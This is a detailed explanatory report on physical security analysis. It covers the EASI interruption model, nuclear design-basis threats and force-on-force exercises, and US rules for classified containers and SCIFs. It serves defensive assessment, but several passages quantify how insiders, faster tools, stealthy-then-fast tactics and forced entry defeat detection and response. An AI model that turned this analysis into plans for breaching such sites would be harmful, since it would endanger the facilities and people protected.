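A small change in guard response time can change the shortcut's result sharply. In the worked path, an intruder at the vault door needs another 300 seconds and the guards take 300 seconds to respond, so an alarm there is just too late. The critical detection point is then the outer door, and the shortcut gives 0.87. If the guards were one second faster, detection at the vault door would count in full and the shortcut would give 0.98. EASI gives 0.77 in both cases because it allows for guards who are slower than average and intruders who are faster.

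The critical detection point can move when the guards' response time or the delay along the path changes. In the 2011 exercise, a saboteur attacks a reactor building and the guards take 146 seconds to respond, which gives a P_I of 0.54. If they respond in 90 seconds, the critical detection point moves further in and P_I rises to 0.88. Adding two minutes of delay at the target then moves the point to the last door and raises P_I to 0.99. Adding a vibration sensor to the inner fence after these changes leaves P_I at 0.99, so the sensor would be a waste of money on this path.

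Sources define P_I differently. A 2015 Sandia presentation defines it as the cumulative detection probability up to the critical detection point, which is the shortcut. *Assessment of Physical Security Modeling and Simulation in the Vulnerability Assessment Process* (Byrum, Pickrell and colleagues, 2025), a report by Sandia and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, also gives it as the product of the probabilities of detection, timely communication and responders deploying as planned. Readers comparing two sites' figures should check that both used the same method.

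### From interruption to stopping the attack

EASI calculates only the probability of interruption, P_I, in the formula for system effectiveness, P_E = P_I × P_N. The probability of neutralization, P_N, requires other methods. EASI assumes that the first responders can at least delay the intruders until reinforcements arrive.

In Sandia's slides, P_N comes from a table based on the number of people fighting on each side. Responders count only if they match the attackers' capabilities and fight. With ten responders against seven attackers, P_N is 0.9, so a P_I of 0.71 gives a system effectiveness of 0.64. With four responders against seven attackers, P_N is 0.06.

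Using a single P_N means assuming that the guards are equally likely to win the fight whether they arrive early or late. Sandia's more general formula gives each detection opportunity its own P_D, P_I and P_N, multiplies the three, and adds the results, weighting each by the chance that earlier sensors missed. In an example with five opportunities, P_N falls from 0.9 to 0.7 for the last two, and the total is 0.56. Using 0.9 throughout would give practically the same total, because late alarms rarely lead to an interruption. The difference would matter more at a site that relies on late detection.

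Some analysts replace the numbers with categories from Very Low to Very High. They rate each detection opportunity by the lowest of its scores, and the whole path by its highest-rated opportunity. Sandia warns that this can give badly wrong results. Six sensors that each detect 35 percent of intruders are rated Low, although together they detect 92 percent. Three probabilities of 0.55 that have to be multiplied are rated Medium, although their product is 0.17. Sandia's rule of thumb is that categories and numbers may disagree when there are more than three or four layers or steps.

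### How much the assumptions matter

**Spread of times.** P_I can depend heavily on the standard deviations, which analysts rarely have enough tests to measure well. For the worked path, P_I is 0.92 if the standard deviations are 10 percent of the mean instead of 30, and 0.68 if they are 50 percent. A wider spread lowers P_I where guards usually arrive in time and raises it where they usually don't.

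The normal curve also allows implausible times. The 0.04 for a 900-second response comes almost entirely from rare cases where the guards arrive in less than half their usual time. If the drive alone takes ten minutes, the true figure is below 0.01. Ozkutuk and Chirayath (2023), in *Vulnerability Assessment of a Physical Protection System Design*, tested this kind of assumption by running a multi-path model with normal, Poisson and uniform distributions.

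EASI and Sandia's delay distributions both treat task times as independent. If the fastest teams are fast at every task, the probability of interruption for the path in the worked example falls from 0.77 to 0.72.

Sensors can also fail together. Suppose the three sensors share a weakness, so that any intruder the vault door's sensor misses was also missed by the other two, and any intruder the outer door's sensor misses was also missed by the fence's. With perfect communication, P_I is then 0.71, compared with 0.78 for independent sensors.

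EASI also gives each alarm an independent 95 percent chance of getting through to the guards. But if their radio is broken when the fence alarm sounds, it will probably still be broken a minute later. If one failure blocks every alarm, P_I cannot exceed 0.95, and for the path with the stronger vault door it falls from 0.95 to 0.92.

In EASI, the intruder performs the tasks as listed, but a real intruder can adapt, working quietly at first and quickly later. Suppose the intruder crosses the fence where its sensor has a P_D of 0.1, and spends 360 seconds getting through the outer door so quietly that its sensor has only a 20 percent chance of detecting the entry. The intruder then opens the vault door in 120 seconds with a better tool. P_I falls to 0.33, although the site hasn't changed and the attack takes longer than before. EASI can calculate this case, but only if the analyst thinks of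 it.

This is the biggest error calculated here and the hardest to put a range on, because nobody can list everything an intruder might try. *Empirical Risk Analysis Methodology for Adversarial Threats against Critical Infrastructure*, a study of the water sector, criticises risk models borrowed from the nuclear industry because users can't define the adversary and lack statistically valid data. P_I avoids part of this objection because it assumes an attack, so it doesn't require an estimate of how often attacks happen. But the task times and detection probabilities still depend on who the attacker is.

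**Insiders.** An employee with a pass can walk through most of the layers without raising an alarm, which removes the early detections that contribute most to P_I. They can also spread the tasks over several days. Sandia's *Developing Vulnerable Paths and Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007), a course on insider protection, therefore teaches analysts to distinguish continuous from discontinuous time sequences. EASI works only for continuous ones. If an insider disables a lock on Monday and comes back on Thursday, the model's "time left" on Monday includes three days in which people might not notice anything.

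### What later software fixed

Sandia had been working on computer models of nuclear sites since 1974, according to its own history, *Safeguards Methodology Development History* (Chapman, Bennett and colleagues, 1979). While EASI ran on calculators, *Safeguards Automated Facility Evaluation (SAFE) Methodology* (Chapman, Grady and colleagues, 1978) described software to evaluate a whole facility. According to Byrum and colleagues, SAFE didn't spread because it ran on mainframes at government laboratories, where experts used it on behalf of the sites. EASI moved to the IBM PC, and Sandia's *PC EASI* (1985) added graphs showing how P_I changes with the inputs.

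ASSESS, a software package released in 1989, ran path searches on ordinary computers. It found the ten paths through a sequence diagram with the lowest P_I and used a simple mathematical model of combat to estimate P_N. Sites soon found the combat model too crude. From about 1992, the US Department of Energy used military simulations in which people controlled the figures on screen. These ran at roughly the speed of a real fight, so each repetition of a 10-minute attack took at least 10 minutes. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the government assumed stronger attackers, and simulations that needed so many operators became impractical.

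Current path tools largely solve the one-path problem. Sandia's *PathTrace* finds the most vulnerable, quickest and stealthiest paths and calculates P_I and the critical detection point for each. Sandia's *Multipath Very-Simplified Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption v. 2.1*, a training tool, searches a sequence diagram for the paths with the lowest P_I. Byrum and colleagues also want path tools to let the user choose where the intruder switches from avoiding detection to moving fast, which would solve part of the problem of an intruder who adapts.

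A path tool can search only the routes in its model, so it will miss an underground passage if nobody gave the analyst the drawings. Byrum and colleagues also stress that "a pathway is not an attack scenario". A path describes the places and methods an intruder uses to reach the target, but leaves out diversions, attacks on the guards and help from an insider.

One recommendation for commercial nuclear sites is to put the detection probabilities into a combat simulation. In each run, the software decides at random whether each sensor detects the attackers, and the defenders react from the moment of detection. The analyst runs each scenario several hundred times and estimates the probability of system effectiveness (P_E) from the share of runs the defenders win, with a statistical correction that keeps the estimate below 1. The analyst doesn't need to multiply separate probabilities of interruption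 (P_I) and neutralization (P_N), because a late alarm already makes the defenders less likely to win in the simulation. Path analysis still helps to choose which scenarios to simulate.

Byrum and colleagues advise against averaging the results of different scenarios, because attackers can choose the one that suits them best. Three scenarios with a P_E of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.5 average 0.8, but a well-informed attacker faces 0.5.

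If the defenders win 270 of 300 simulation runs, the simulated P_E is about 0.9, give or take 0.03. More runs would reduce this random error, but they wouldn't correct a detection probability that is too high for a careful intruder. Byrum and colleagues therefore recommend also varying the uncertain inputs and reporting a range. In their example, which uses invented data, P_E has a 50 percent chance of being at least 0.89 and a 95 percent chance of being at least 0.75. Reporting only the 0.89 would make a site look much safer than reporting only the 0.75, although both figures come from the same analysis.

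Byrum and colleagues call insider threats challenging to analyse and say that some methods for outsiders can be adapted. ASSESS had a separate module for insiders, and its successor, ATLAS, used that module's detection probabilities to analyse violent insiders. The government decided not to build the module into ATLAS, partly because it considered a new combat simulation more important.

The IAEA's *Nuclear Security Assessment Methodologies for Regulated Facilities* (2019) applies a common assessment method to a nuclear power plant, an irradiator facility and a transport of radioactive material. *Security modelling and simulation software to support risk decision-making* (2024), from Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, reports an expert panel's finding that simulation could complement traditional methods, but that its value depends on competent users and the integrity of the software and its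 data.

Site models are also becoming more detailed. In *iFAN Ecosystem*, Do, Meece and colleagues (2026) built a three-dimensional nuclear plant in a game engine and connected it to a simulator of the plant's physics. They list physical security testing among its uses, as well as robot inspection and staff training. Such a model could show distances and lines of sight that a sequence diagram leaves out, but it would still need measured delay times and detection probabilities.

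Byrum and colleagues consider human behaviour in combat too complicated to simulate reliably, and say that fatigue and poor training often show up only when people act out an attack on the real site. They reject simulation as a substitute for these exercises and want the exercise results to supply the times and probabilities that the software uses.

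## Design-basis threats and attack exercises at nuclear sites

Task times and detection probabilities depend on who is attacking, so an analyst must assume a particular attacker before calculating P_I. At nuclear sites the government specifies that attacker in the design-basis threat (DBT). In the United States the regulator also tests the operator's guards with mock attacks, known as force-on-force exercises.

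### The attacker in the rules

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the country's civilian reactors and fuel plants, has had DBTs in its regulations since 1979 and revises them when it thinks the threat has changed. One DBT covers radiological sabotage, or damaging a plant so that it releases radiation. The other covers theft of plutonium, uranium-233 or highly enriched uranium. Power reactors have to defend against sabotage, and two fuel plants, in Virginia and Tennessee, have to defend against both sabotage and theft.

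The two descriptions are nearly identical in *§ 73.1 Purpose and scope* of the eCFR, the online text of the federal regulations. The attackers may arrive in one group or several and use force, stealth or deception. They have military skills, are willing to kill or be killed, and know which equipment to target. They carry automatic weapons with silencers, explosives and incapacitating agents, and may use land and water vehicles. An insider may help by passing on information, disabling alarms or joining the fight. Operators must also plan for an internal threat, vehicle bombs on land and water, and a cyber attack.

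The public text of the design-basis threat doesn't give the number of attackers or the size of the bomb. Publishing these figures would tell a real attacker how many people and how much explosive to bring. But without them, outsiders cannot recalculate a plant's P_I or judge how demanding the threat is.

The assumed threat grew after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The NRC imposed new DBTs on existing sites by order on 29 April 2003. It proposed adding them to its general regulations in 2005 and did so in *Design Basis Threat* (2007). According to *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it’s September 10, 2001* (Lyman, 2026), the NRC increased the assumed size of the attacking force but never required defences against attack by jets or drones. Lyman directs nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that has long pressed for stricter rules. A plant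 can therefore have a high P_I against its DBT but no protection against an aircraft.

Section 73.55 of the regulations requires power reactor operators to detect, assess, interdict and neutralize the sabotage threat with "high assurance", but gives no percentage for it. In 2016 the commissioners decided that "high assurance" was equivalent to the "reasonable assurance" they require in reactor safety, and that security rules shouldn't aim for zero risk.

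### The same site against different attackers

P_I depends on the assumed attacker. In the previous section's example path, the intruder needed 90 seconds to get through the outer door and 240 seconds for the vault door, and P_I was 0.77. In the table, the path is the same and only the attacker differs.

| Attacker | P_I |
|---|---|
| Original intruder | 0.77 |
| Insider has switched off the fence and outer-door sensors | 0.43 |
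| Better tools halve the time at both doors | 0.27 |
| Better tools and the insider | 0.10 |

The barriers, installed sensors and guards are the same in all four rows. A site that quotes its P_I without specifying the attacker leaves out the most important assumption, and this will also apply to AI data centers.

### Whether to estimate the probability of an attack

P_I is also conditional on an attack happening, and someone deciding how much to spend on security may want to know how likely an attack is. Engineers who study accidents calculate risk by multiplying how often something goes wrong by the chance that it leads to harm and by the size of the harm. In the Sandia slide presentation *Risk Informed Management of Enterprise Security (RIMES)*, Wyss (2022) argues that analysts can estimate the probability of an attack in a similar way, but that the estimate is of little use for managing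 risk.

His main objection is that the three numbers depend on each other. Attackers choose targets partly for the damage and the chance of success, whereas a pipe is no more likely to burst just because its leak would do more damage. Norman Rasmussen, the MIT professor who pioneered this kind of accident analysis for reactors, made a related point in 1976, when he doubted that it could quantify security risks.

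Suppose two plants each face a 1 percent chance of attack in a year. An attack would succeed 10 percent of the time at plant A and 20 percent at plant B, so the expected number of successful attacks is 0.003 a year. Better guards at B then cut the chance of success there to 5 percent. If the attack probabilities stay fixed, the total falls by half, to 0.0015. But if the attackers who would have gone to B now go to A, the total falls by only a third, to 0.002, and A's risk doubles although nothing at A has changed. The formula can't predict this shift, so an analyst has to ask the experts for new attack probabilities.

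The other objection is that the probability of an attack is very uncertain. To estimate it, someone has to judge whether a group will exist that wants this outcome, finds a weakness, obtains the weapons, accepts the risk of failure, and prefers this target to every other. If the estimate ranges from once in 100 years to once in 100,000 years, the calculated risk also has a thousandfold range, which makes it hard to see the effect of an upgrade that halves the attackers' chance of success. Reporting only a single figure hides this uncertainty. The probability can also change suddenly if a new group forms.

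Wyss would rank attacks by difficulty rather than by probability. An attack is difficult if it needs many trained people, several insiders, rare tools or precise coordination. Managers would start with the attacks that are both easy and highly damaging. Difficulty depends on the target, so it changes more slowly than attackers' intentions. He still considers the probability of attack useful in the short term, when intelligence points to particular targets and officials can move protection there quickly.

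Wyss includes the DBT among the traditional tools he blames for misleading numbers and bad decisions. A plant that defeats a DBT of, say, seven attackers passes, whether it would lose to eight or hold out against 20. A difficulty ranking would show that margin. But the ranking also rests on expert judgment, and a manager still has to decide when an attack is difficult enough, which requires some view of the attackers. Wyss's argument seems strongest for choosing between upgrades. It helps less with setting the total budget, which depends on how likely an attack is.

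### How a mock attack works

Exercises test guards more realistically than a formula does. NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*, which covers 2025, describes a two-phase inspection. Inspectors first walk the site, study the guards' positions and use a model of the plant to play through attacks. With advice from active-duty members of US Special Operations Command, they then write scenarios that target the weaknesses they found.

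In the second phase, a mock adversary force carries out the attack. At a power plant, it tries to reach and simulate destroying a complete "target set", the smallest combination of equipment or operator actions whose loss would probably damage the reactor core or expose the spent fuel. Electronic equipment simulates the weapons and explosives. One guard force fights the mock attackers while a second keeps protecting the plant.

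The NRC has run attack exercises at nuclear plants since 1991. It visited each plant about once every eight years until 2001 and has visited every three years since, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). In 2005, Congress wrote the three-year interval into law and required the NRC to limit conflicts of interest. Through 2025, a visit normally included two exercises.

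The NRC sorted exercise results into four categories. An exercise was effective if the guards properly carried out the approved protective strategy, and ineffective if they didn't. It was marginal if they saved only part of a target set. It was indeterminate if something distorted the result, for example if the guards won with tactics that weren't in their plan or training.

An exercise is ineffective when the site fails to demonstrate its strategy. That can include losing the fight, but the two aren't the same, so the number of failures can't be converted directly into a probability that attackers would succeed.

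### The results

In 2025, the NRC completed 18 force-on-force inspections, 17 at power plants and one at a fuel plant. These included 33 exercises, of which 30 were effective, one marginal and two ineffective. Three more exercises were cancelled, two because of the weather and one because government funding had lapsed.

| Year | Ineffective exercises |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 1 |
| 2019 | 1 |
| 2020 | 0 |
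| 2021 | 1 |
| 2022 | 2 |
| 2023 | 1 |
| 2024 | 0 |
| 2025 | 2 |

The NRC carried out 18 of these inspections in 2023 as well. At that rate, eight failures in eight years would be about one for every 18 inspections, or about 6 percent. This is consistent with Lyman's estimate that 5 to 10 percent of plants fail each year, especially as the pandemic disrupted some of the inspections.

Plants did much worse in the 1990s. Lyman reports that the NRC had tested 57 of the 68 operating plants by 1998, and that guards at 27 of those tested failed to prevent mock attackers from causing a simulated meltdown. The owners had strengthened their security before the tests. The NRC cancelled the program that summer and reinstated it after staff members took their objections to the press. The two periods used different threats and scoring, so the rates aren't strictly comparable, but Lyman, a persistent critic,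 agrees that plants have improved significantly.

All eight ineffective exercises since 2018 led to findings of "very low" security significance, the lowest of four colour-coded grades. For such findings, the operator has to correct the problem and the NRC takes no further action. That grade seems mild for a failure in the most realistic test a plant gets.

### What critics object to

A few exercises at a site give little information about its pass rate, for the same statistical reasons as in sensor trials. If a site passes two exercises out of two, the result shows only that it would pass at least 22 percent of such exercises, at 95 percent confidence. A site with an even chance in each exercise would pass both one time in four. The 2025 results for all sites together, two failures in 33, support an average pass rate of at least about 82 percent at the same confidence, but the rate at any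 one plant could be quite different. Combining a plant's results over 20 years would give a larger sample, although the guards, the equipment and perhaps the threat would have changed.

In *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), NRC staff defended two as the best number of exercises. A single exercise may end quickly, involve few of the guards, or test only one line of attack.

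Plants know the date of an exercise in advance because they need to put a second guard force on duty to protect the site during it. As a result, the guards being tested are rested, equipped and expecting an attack. In the 1990s, some owners also added security before the NRC arrived. The exercises are therefore poor evidence of how guards would perform on an ordinary night shift, and the high failure rate of that decade is more worrying because the plants had prepared.

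Exercises use simulated weapons, with laser equipment to record hits, and controllers sometimes stop the action. The NRC staff accept that these "artificialities" can distort a result. One example they give is an attack through a narrow opening in a security boundary that no guard watches, where simulation is unrealistic and can be unfair to one side or the other. Their answer is to stop testing such tactics in exercises and assess them in other inspections. This removes misleading results, but nobody then tries those routes against live guards.

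A force-on-force inspection took about 393 hours of inspectors' time per plant every three years. That averaged 131 hours a year, nearly half of the 287 spent annually on all routine security inspections of a plant. The operator also has its own costs, such as paying for a second guard force.

### Who runs the exercises after 2028

In May 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14300 told the NRC to rewrite its regulations, reduce unnecessary security burdens and respond to "credible risks". In February 2026, the NRC staff proposed keeping two exercises but holding them in one visit. The NRC would choose the target, the line of attack and the attackers' abilities, and the operator could then write the detailed scenario, subject to NRC approval. The staff also wanted to drop the labels "effective" and "ineffective", because they encouraged a "win or lose" attitude and arguments over the planning.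 A failed exercise would no longer count as a violation in itself, but operators would still have to fix the problems it exposed.

The commissioners went further in April. In NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), they approved dropping the labels and giving operators a larger role, but limited each inspection to one exercise run by the NRC and one run by the operator and inspected by the NRC. After the current cycle ends in 2028, the NRC will only observe one exercise run by the operator. It also plans to move away from supplying the mock attackers and the laser equipment. The commissioners directed staff to adjust oversight promptly if performance declines significantly.

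Jeremy Groom, a senior NRC official, told Nuclear News that the agency would still choose the target and that operators' knowledge of their plants would make the scenarios more realistic. He also expected both sides to learn more once the exercises were no longer scored. Lyman considers the plan "legally dubious". The 2005 law requires the NRC to "conduct" security evaluations that include force-on-force exercises, and the disagreement is over whether watching the operator's exercise meets that requirement. Lyman recalls that the nuclear industry proposed much the same system before 2001, and that the officer who then led the NRC's exercises dismissed it as rubber-stamping.

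The staff also plan to adopt a scoring method that limits how many features of the DBT a single exercise scenario can include. The industry developed the method, which is similar to one the Department of Energy uses. The staff want scenarios that a private security force can reasonably be expected to defeat. The limit would avoid far-fetched combinations, but an operator that calculates its P_I for the full DBT could no longer treat an exercise as a test of the same attack.

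### The proposed rule of June 2026

The NRC also proposed to change the rules themselves, in NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), which was open for comment until 27 July.

| | Current rule | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | High assurance | Reasonable assurance |
| What the operator must prevent | Significant core damage and spent-fuel sabotage | A release of radiation above set dose values |
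| Armed responders | At least ten | As many as the operator's strategy needs |
| Tactical drills | Four a year | Two a year |
| Each guard takes part in a force-on-force exercise | Every year | Every three years |

The operator would still have to hold at least one full exercise a year. A plant whose design made a large release impossible, without relying on guards, sensors or operators, would be exempt from most of section 73.55. This is sensible in principle, because the guards' arrival time matters less if attackers can't cause a large release. Existing plants could keep their current arrangements.

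Operators could also rely partly on the police or other outside forces, or entirely on them if the commissioners approved. In the worked path, guards who needed 15 minutes almost never arrived in time, so a site relying on police that far away would need to delay attackers much longer after the first alarm.

The NRC estimates that the whole package, which includes changes to drug testing, would save $561 million to $1.01 billion over 30 years, almost all of it for the industry. The agency argues that guards' training programs are mature and that modern sensors have made old requirements such as minimum lighting outdated. Lyman objects most to the dose threshold. He thinks attackers could cause a meltdown as severe as the one at Three Mile Island in 1979 without the NRC counting it as sabotage. The NRC says in the proposal that existing reactors would comply by continuing to prevent core damage,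 but the new standard wouldn't require them to.

### Checking a calculated P_I against an exercise

Exercises are best at measuring response time. Each exercise, and each drill in which the guards run to their positions, gives one measurement of it. The table shows how much a few such measurements can narrow the estimate of P_I for the worked path, assuming that response time has a true mean of 300 seconds and a standard deviation of 90 seconds.

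| Response times recorded | Typical error in the average | P_I calculated from that average |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64 s | 0.60 to 0.89 |
| 6 | 37 s | 0.68 to 0.84 |
| 12 | 26 s | 0.71 to 0.82 |

Under the proposed rule, a site would hold six tactical drills in three years instead of 12, so its estimates of guard response times would be only modestly less precise. Two exercises alone would leave a wide range of possible response times. All of these times also come from guards who know a drill is coming.

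The result of the fight is less useful for testing the probability of interruption (P_I), because it combines interruption with neutralization, and guards may arrive late and still win. To test P_I, controllers would need to record when the first alarm sounded, when the guards arrived and how much work the attackers still had to do.

Detection and delay are harder to check. An alarm-station operator who knows about the exercise will probably take an alarm seriously, but operators had no warning of the 2012 break-in at the Y-12 weapons plant in Tennessee. An exercise can't measure the delay at a barrier if the attackers only pretend to blow it open. The controllers have to assign a breaching time, presumably from the same kind of data the analyst used, so an error in those data would affect both the model and the exercise.

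Exercises are still better at showing that a P_I estimate is wrong than at confirming that it is right. A single exercise can show that the model was incomplete if skilled attackers reach the target by a route the analyst never considered. This depends on the attackers devising their own plan. Groom points out that operators know their plants well, but an operator who left a route out of the model will probably leave it out of the exercise scenario too.

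## Classified storage as a system of container, alarm and response time

The United States government also uses timed protection for classified information, which a thief can steal by reading or photographing it. It sets a minimum time that an approved cabinet must resist entry and a maximum time for responding to the alarm. The maximum response time is longer than the minimum time for forced entry.

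### Three times for one cabinet

Federal agencies keep most locked-up secrets in steel cabinets approved by the General Services Administration (GSA), the agency that buys supplies for the government. GSA rates the cabinets separately for surreptitious entry (no trace), covert entry (traces an inspection can find) and forced entry (obvious damage). GSA (2026) gives these minimum times in its purchasing guide:

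| Kind of entry | Class 5 | Class 6 | Class 5-W, for weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surreptitious | 20 man-hours | 20 man-hours | no requirement |
| Covert | 30 man-minutes | 30 man-minutes | no requirement |
| Forced | 10 man-minutes | no requirement | 10 man-minutes |

A man-minute is one person working for one minute, so two people who can share the work equally would use 10 man-minutes in five minutes. GSA approves both Class 5 and Class 6 for information up to Top Secret. GSA's *Cabinet, Security, Information Processing System Storage, Class 5* sets the same three times for cabinets that hold computers.

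The protection times depend on which tools testers may use, as safe ratings do. GSA's *Filing Cabinet, Security, Maps and Plans, General Filing and Storage* (2015), an amendment to the specification for map cabinets, limits forced-entry testers to unpowered tools. Covert-entry testers may use electric drills up to 5,000 revolutions per minute, levers up to 30 inches long and a small propane or butane torch, but no acetylene or explosives. Surreptitious-entry testers may use any tool. The 10 minutes of forced-entry protection therefore do not show how long a cabinet would resist a cordless angle grinder. UL's testers, by contrast, can use portable electric tools even on a TL-15 safe.

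The same attack takes longer on GSA's clock than on UL's, which counts only net working time. In the government's filing-cabinet tests, the clock starts when the testers pick up their equipment to approach the cabinet, and it normally keeps running while they change or repair tools.

### Alarms and inspections

The federal regulation on storing classified information, eCFR's *§ 2001.43 Storage*, requires storage conditions "designed to deter and detect unauthorized access", with no mention of delay. The requirements depend on the classification level and on whether the material is in a container (closed storage) or left out in a protected room (open storage).

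| Material | Where it is | What the site needs as well |
|---|---|---|
| Top Secret | Approved container | One of: an inspection every two hours; an alarm with a response within 15 minutes; security in depth and an approved high-security lock |
| Top Secret | Open storage with security in depth | An alarm with a response within 15 minutes |
| Top Secret | Open storage without it | An alarm with a response within five minutes |
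| Secret | Approved container | Nothing |
| Secret | Open storage | Security in depth, and either an inspection every four hours or an alarm with a response within 30 minutes |
| Confidential | Any of the above | Nothing |

Security in depth means additional layers of protection around the room, such as a guarded base or a building with its own access controls. The employee who inspects a Top Secret container needs only a Secret clearance, because the inspection doesn't involve reading the contents.

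### Container and response on one timeline

Suppose Top Secret papers are in an approved container in an office with an alarm. An intruder working alone sets off the alarm on entering, starts on the container at once, and takes exactly the rated time to open it. The responders take the full 15 minutes. The last column shows what would happen if the site had chosen inspections every two hours instead of the alarm.

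| Attack | Time needed | With the alarm | With inspections every two hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surreptitious | 20 hours | Responders arrive 19 hours 45 minutes early | Ten inspections take place during the work |
| Covert | 30 minutes | Responders arrive 15 minutes early | Intruder can finish between inspections |
| Forced, Class 5 | 10 minutes | Responders arrive 5 minutes late | Intruder can finish, and the next inspection finds the damage |
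| Forced, Class 6 | No minimum | Responders may arrive almost 15 minutes late | Same as Class 5 |

The system works very well against surreptitious entry, less well against covert entry, and fails against forced entry. If two people could share the work of a covert entry, they would finish as the responders arrived. Where inspections are used instead of an alarm, an intruder has time to get in and leave between rounds. Covert entry by definition leaves detectable traces, but an employee on a routine round may not notice them.

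Secret papers in an approved container require no alarm or inspection, so the rules don't ensure that anyone would detect an intruder within the 20 hours a surreptitious entry should take. An office that closes at 6 p.m. on Friday and opens at 8 a.m. on Monday is empty for 62 hours, about three times as long.

### Rooms for the most sensitive intelligence

Sensitive compartmented information is intelligence that only people approved for a particular programme may see. They work on it in rooms called sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs). Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705), issued in 2010, sets the standards for SCIFs, and builders follow the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021). The alarm response times for SCIFs inside the United States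 come from the same federal rule.

The specifications suggest walls with three layers of plasterboard in total for closed storage and for open storage with security in depth. Open storage without security in depth also needs steel mesh or half-inch plywood in the wall. Outside the United States, the specifications treat those reinforced walls as providing five minutes of forced-entry protection.

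| Room | Forced-entry time of the barrier | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Open storage in the US, with security in depth | None stated | 15 min |
| Open storage in the US, without it | 5 min, if the figure for sites abroad applies | 5 min |
| Open storage abroad, lower-threat categories | 5 min | 5 min |
| Open storage abroad, highest-threat category | 15 min of tool work, for the weakest vault panels allowed | 5 min |
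| Closed storage abroad | 5 min, plus up to 10 for a container | 15 min |

Only the fourth row gives responders a clear margin, and the second and third give them none. Some of the five-minute walls in the Army's 1995 tests gave way in under three minutes. Those walls had a different design, so the results don't transfer directly, but a site that matches a five-minute wall with a five-minute response should expect its responders to sometimes arrive too late.

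The first row is the oddest because it combines the weakest wall with the longest response time. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center justifies this with security in depth, which it describes as factors that make detection more likely before anyone gets into the SCIF. An alarmed office surrounding the room would do that, but a fenced compound with a controlled gate also qualifies on its own. If the fence has no sensor, an intruder can climb it at night without setting off an alarm, yet responders are still allowed the extra ten minutes. The official who accredits the SCIF can refuse to accept the fence.

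The specifications also require motion sensors to raise an alarm in at least three of every four trials in which a tester walks four steps at about 30 inches a second. The test doesn't cover crawling. This 75 percent minimum is lower than the 90 percent that a high-security site might require. An intruder who crosses a whole room gives the sensor several chances, so the overall detection probability (P_D) should be above 75 percent unless the route runs through a blind spot.

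### What the container is for

If the container can't hold out until someone arrives, its most likely purpose is to make undetected entry very hard and forced entry obvious, so that officials know when a secret is lost. Suppose a thief copies a list of cipher keys. If the owners find the cabinet broken open, they change the keys and the list becomes nearly useless, but if they notice nothing, the thief's employers may read their messages for months.

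If this is right, the rules should be strict about hidden entry and relaxed about forced entry for information, and the reverse for items, such as weapons, that a thief can still use after the owner discovers the theft. The GSA classes fit this well. A Class 6 cabinet, which GSA describes as typically for documents, maps and plans, has no forced-entry requirement. A Class 5-W cabinet, for weapons, has only a forced-entry requirement. Ordinary Class 5 cabinets, which have all three ratings, typically hold cash, jewels and controlled drugs, though agencies may also use them for documents.

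The SCIF specifications also emphasize detection. Their stated aims include "the detection of unauthorized entry" but not the interception of an intruder. A SCIF in the United States used only for closed storage, with no classified conversations, has no forced-entry requirement. The walls of mobile units must be strong enough "to reveal evidence of physical penetration". Staff must treat every alarm as an unauthorized entry until they resolve it, and the alarm system may not reset itself. The first responders protect the room. Someone cleared for the material must then inspect the inside within 60 minutes, unless the accrediting official sets another time. An hour is reasonable for finding out what happened, though far too long for catching an intruder.

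Recent changes to ICD 705 also focus on losses that nobody would notice. The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) reports that SCIFs must now have shielding against radio signals built into their walls, ceilings and doors, and that many existing ones will need a complete rebuild. A January 2025 memorandum gives all American SCIFs until the end of 2028 to comply with ICD 705, according to the Security Industry Association's *Modernizing the Secure Area* (2026), a guest article by a security manager at Honeywell Aerospace. He estimates that a compliant room costs several times as much as ordinary office space.

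Detection alone doesn't explain these times. If officials only needed to know about a break-in, they wouldn't need a five-minute response or, abroad, five-minute walls. A fast response has some value even when responders arrive after the container is open. With a Class 5 container and a 15-minute response, a lone intruder has about five minutes with the contents, which is enough to grab a folder but perhaps not to photograph a whole drawer. Responders may also catch the thief leaving with the papers, and that prospect may deter some people from trying. The times seem to serve several purposes, of which detection is the most consistent.

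Knowing about a loss also helps much less with some secrets than with others. Officials can replace cipher keys in a day, but they can't change the physics behind a weapon design, and copied model weights pose the same problem. A system that reliably reports the theft of such secrets after 15 minutes has still failed to protect them.

Signs of forced entry reveal a break-in only when someone sees them. If burglars smash a cabinet of Secret papers on Friday evening, the damage may go unnoticed until Monday morning, since the rule requires neither an alarm nor inspections there. The damage also doesn't show which pages the burglars read, so officials would have to assume that everything inside is compromised.

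### Who chose the numbers

GSA sets the container times in its specifications, which are meant to conform to a directive of the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which oversees the government's classification system. The ratings have changed a good deal. The DoD Lock Program's *Introduction to GSA approved Security Containers*, a Navy-run reference page, lists four early classes, produced between 1954 and 1982, that offered only 20 or 30 minutes against surreptitious entry. That term included covert entry until October 1990. The government is now withdrawing approval from cabinets of that generation. Classes 3 and 4 lost approval in October 2025, when the oldest were 69 years old, and the last cabinets with the old black labels will lose it by October 2028. GSA cites the cabinets' age, a lack of spare parts and security concerns.

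The response times come from the storage rule, whose current version the government published in the Federal Register's *Classified National Security Information* (2010). An earlier text, reproduced by the legal website Chan Robles, already sets 15 minutes for open storage with security in depth and five without. The rule gives no reason for these figures. They may reflect what guard forces could manage at the time, but that is a guess.

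Some evidence supports the container times, though little of it is public. The government tests each design before approving it and, under GSA's *Filing Cabinet, Security, Maps and Plans, General Filing, and Storage* (2001), keeps testing approved cabinets. If someone develops a method of entry that the specification covers, the model comes off the approved list until the manufacturer fixes the weakness. A fast attack with a power saw wouldn't count as forced entry, because the tests exclude power tools.

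GSA has used its power to remove products. In September 2017 it took a Class 5 cabinet made by Fedsafes off its list after repeated re-evaluations gave inconsistent results that the company failed to resolve. This is good evidence that the retests are real. But cabinets that Fedsafes had already sold kept their approval, so some offices may still rely on 10 minutes of delay that the design did not reliably provide.

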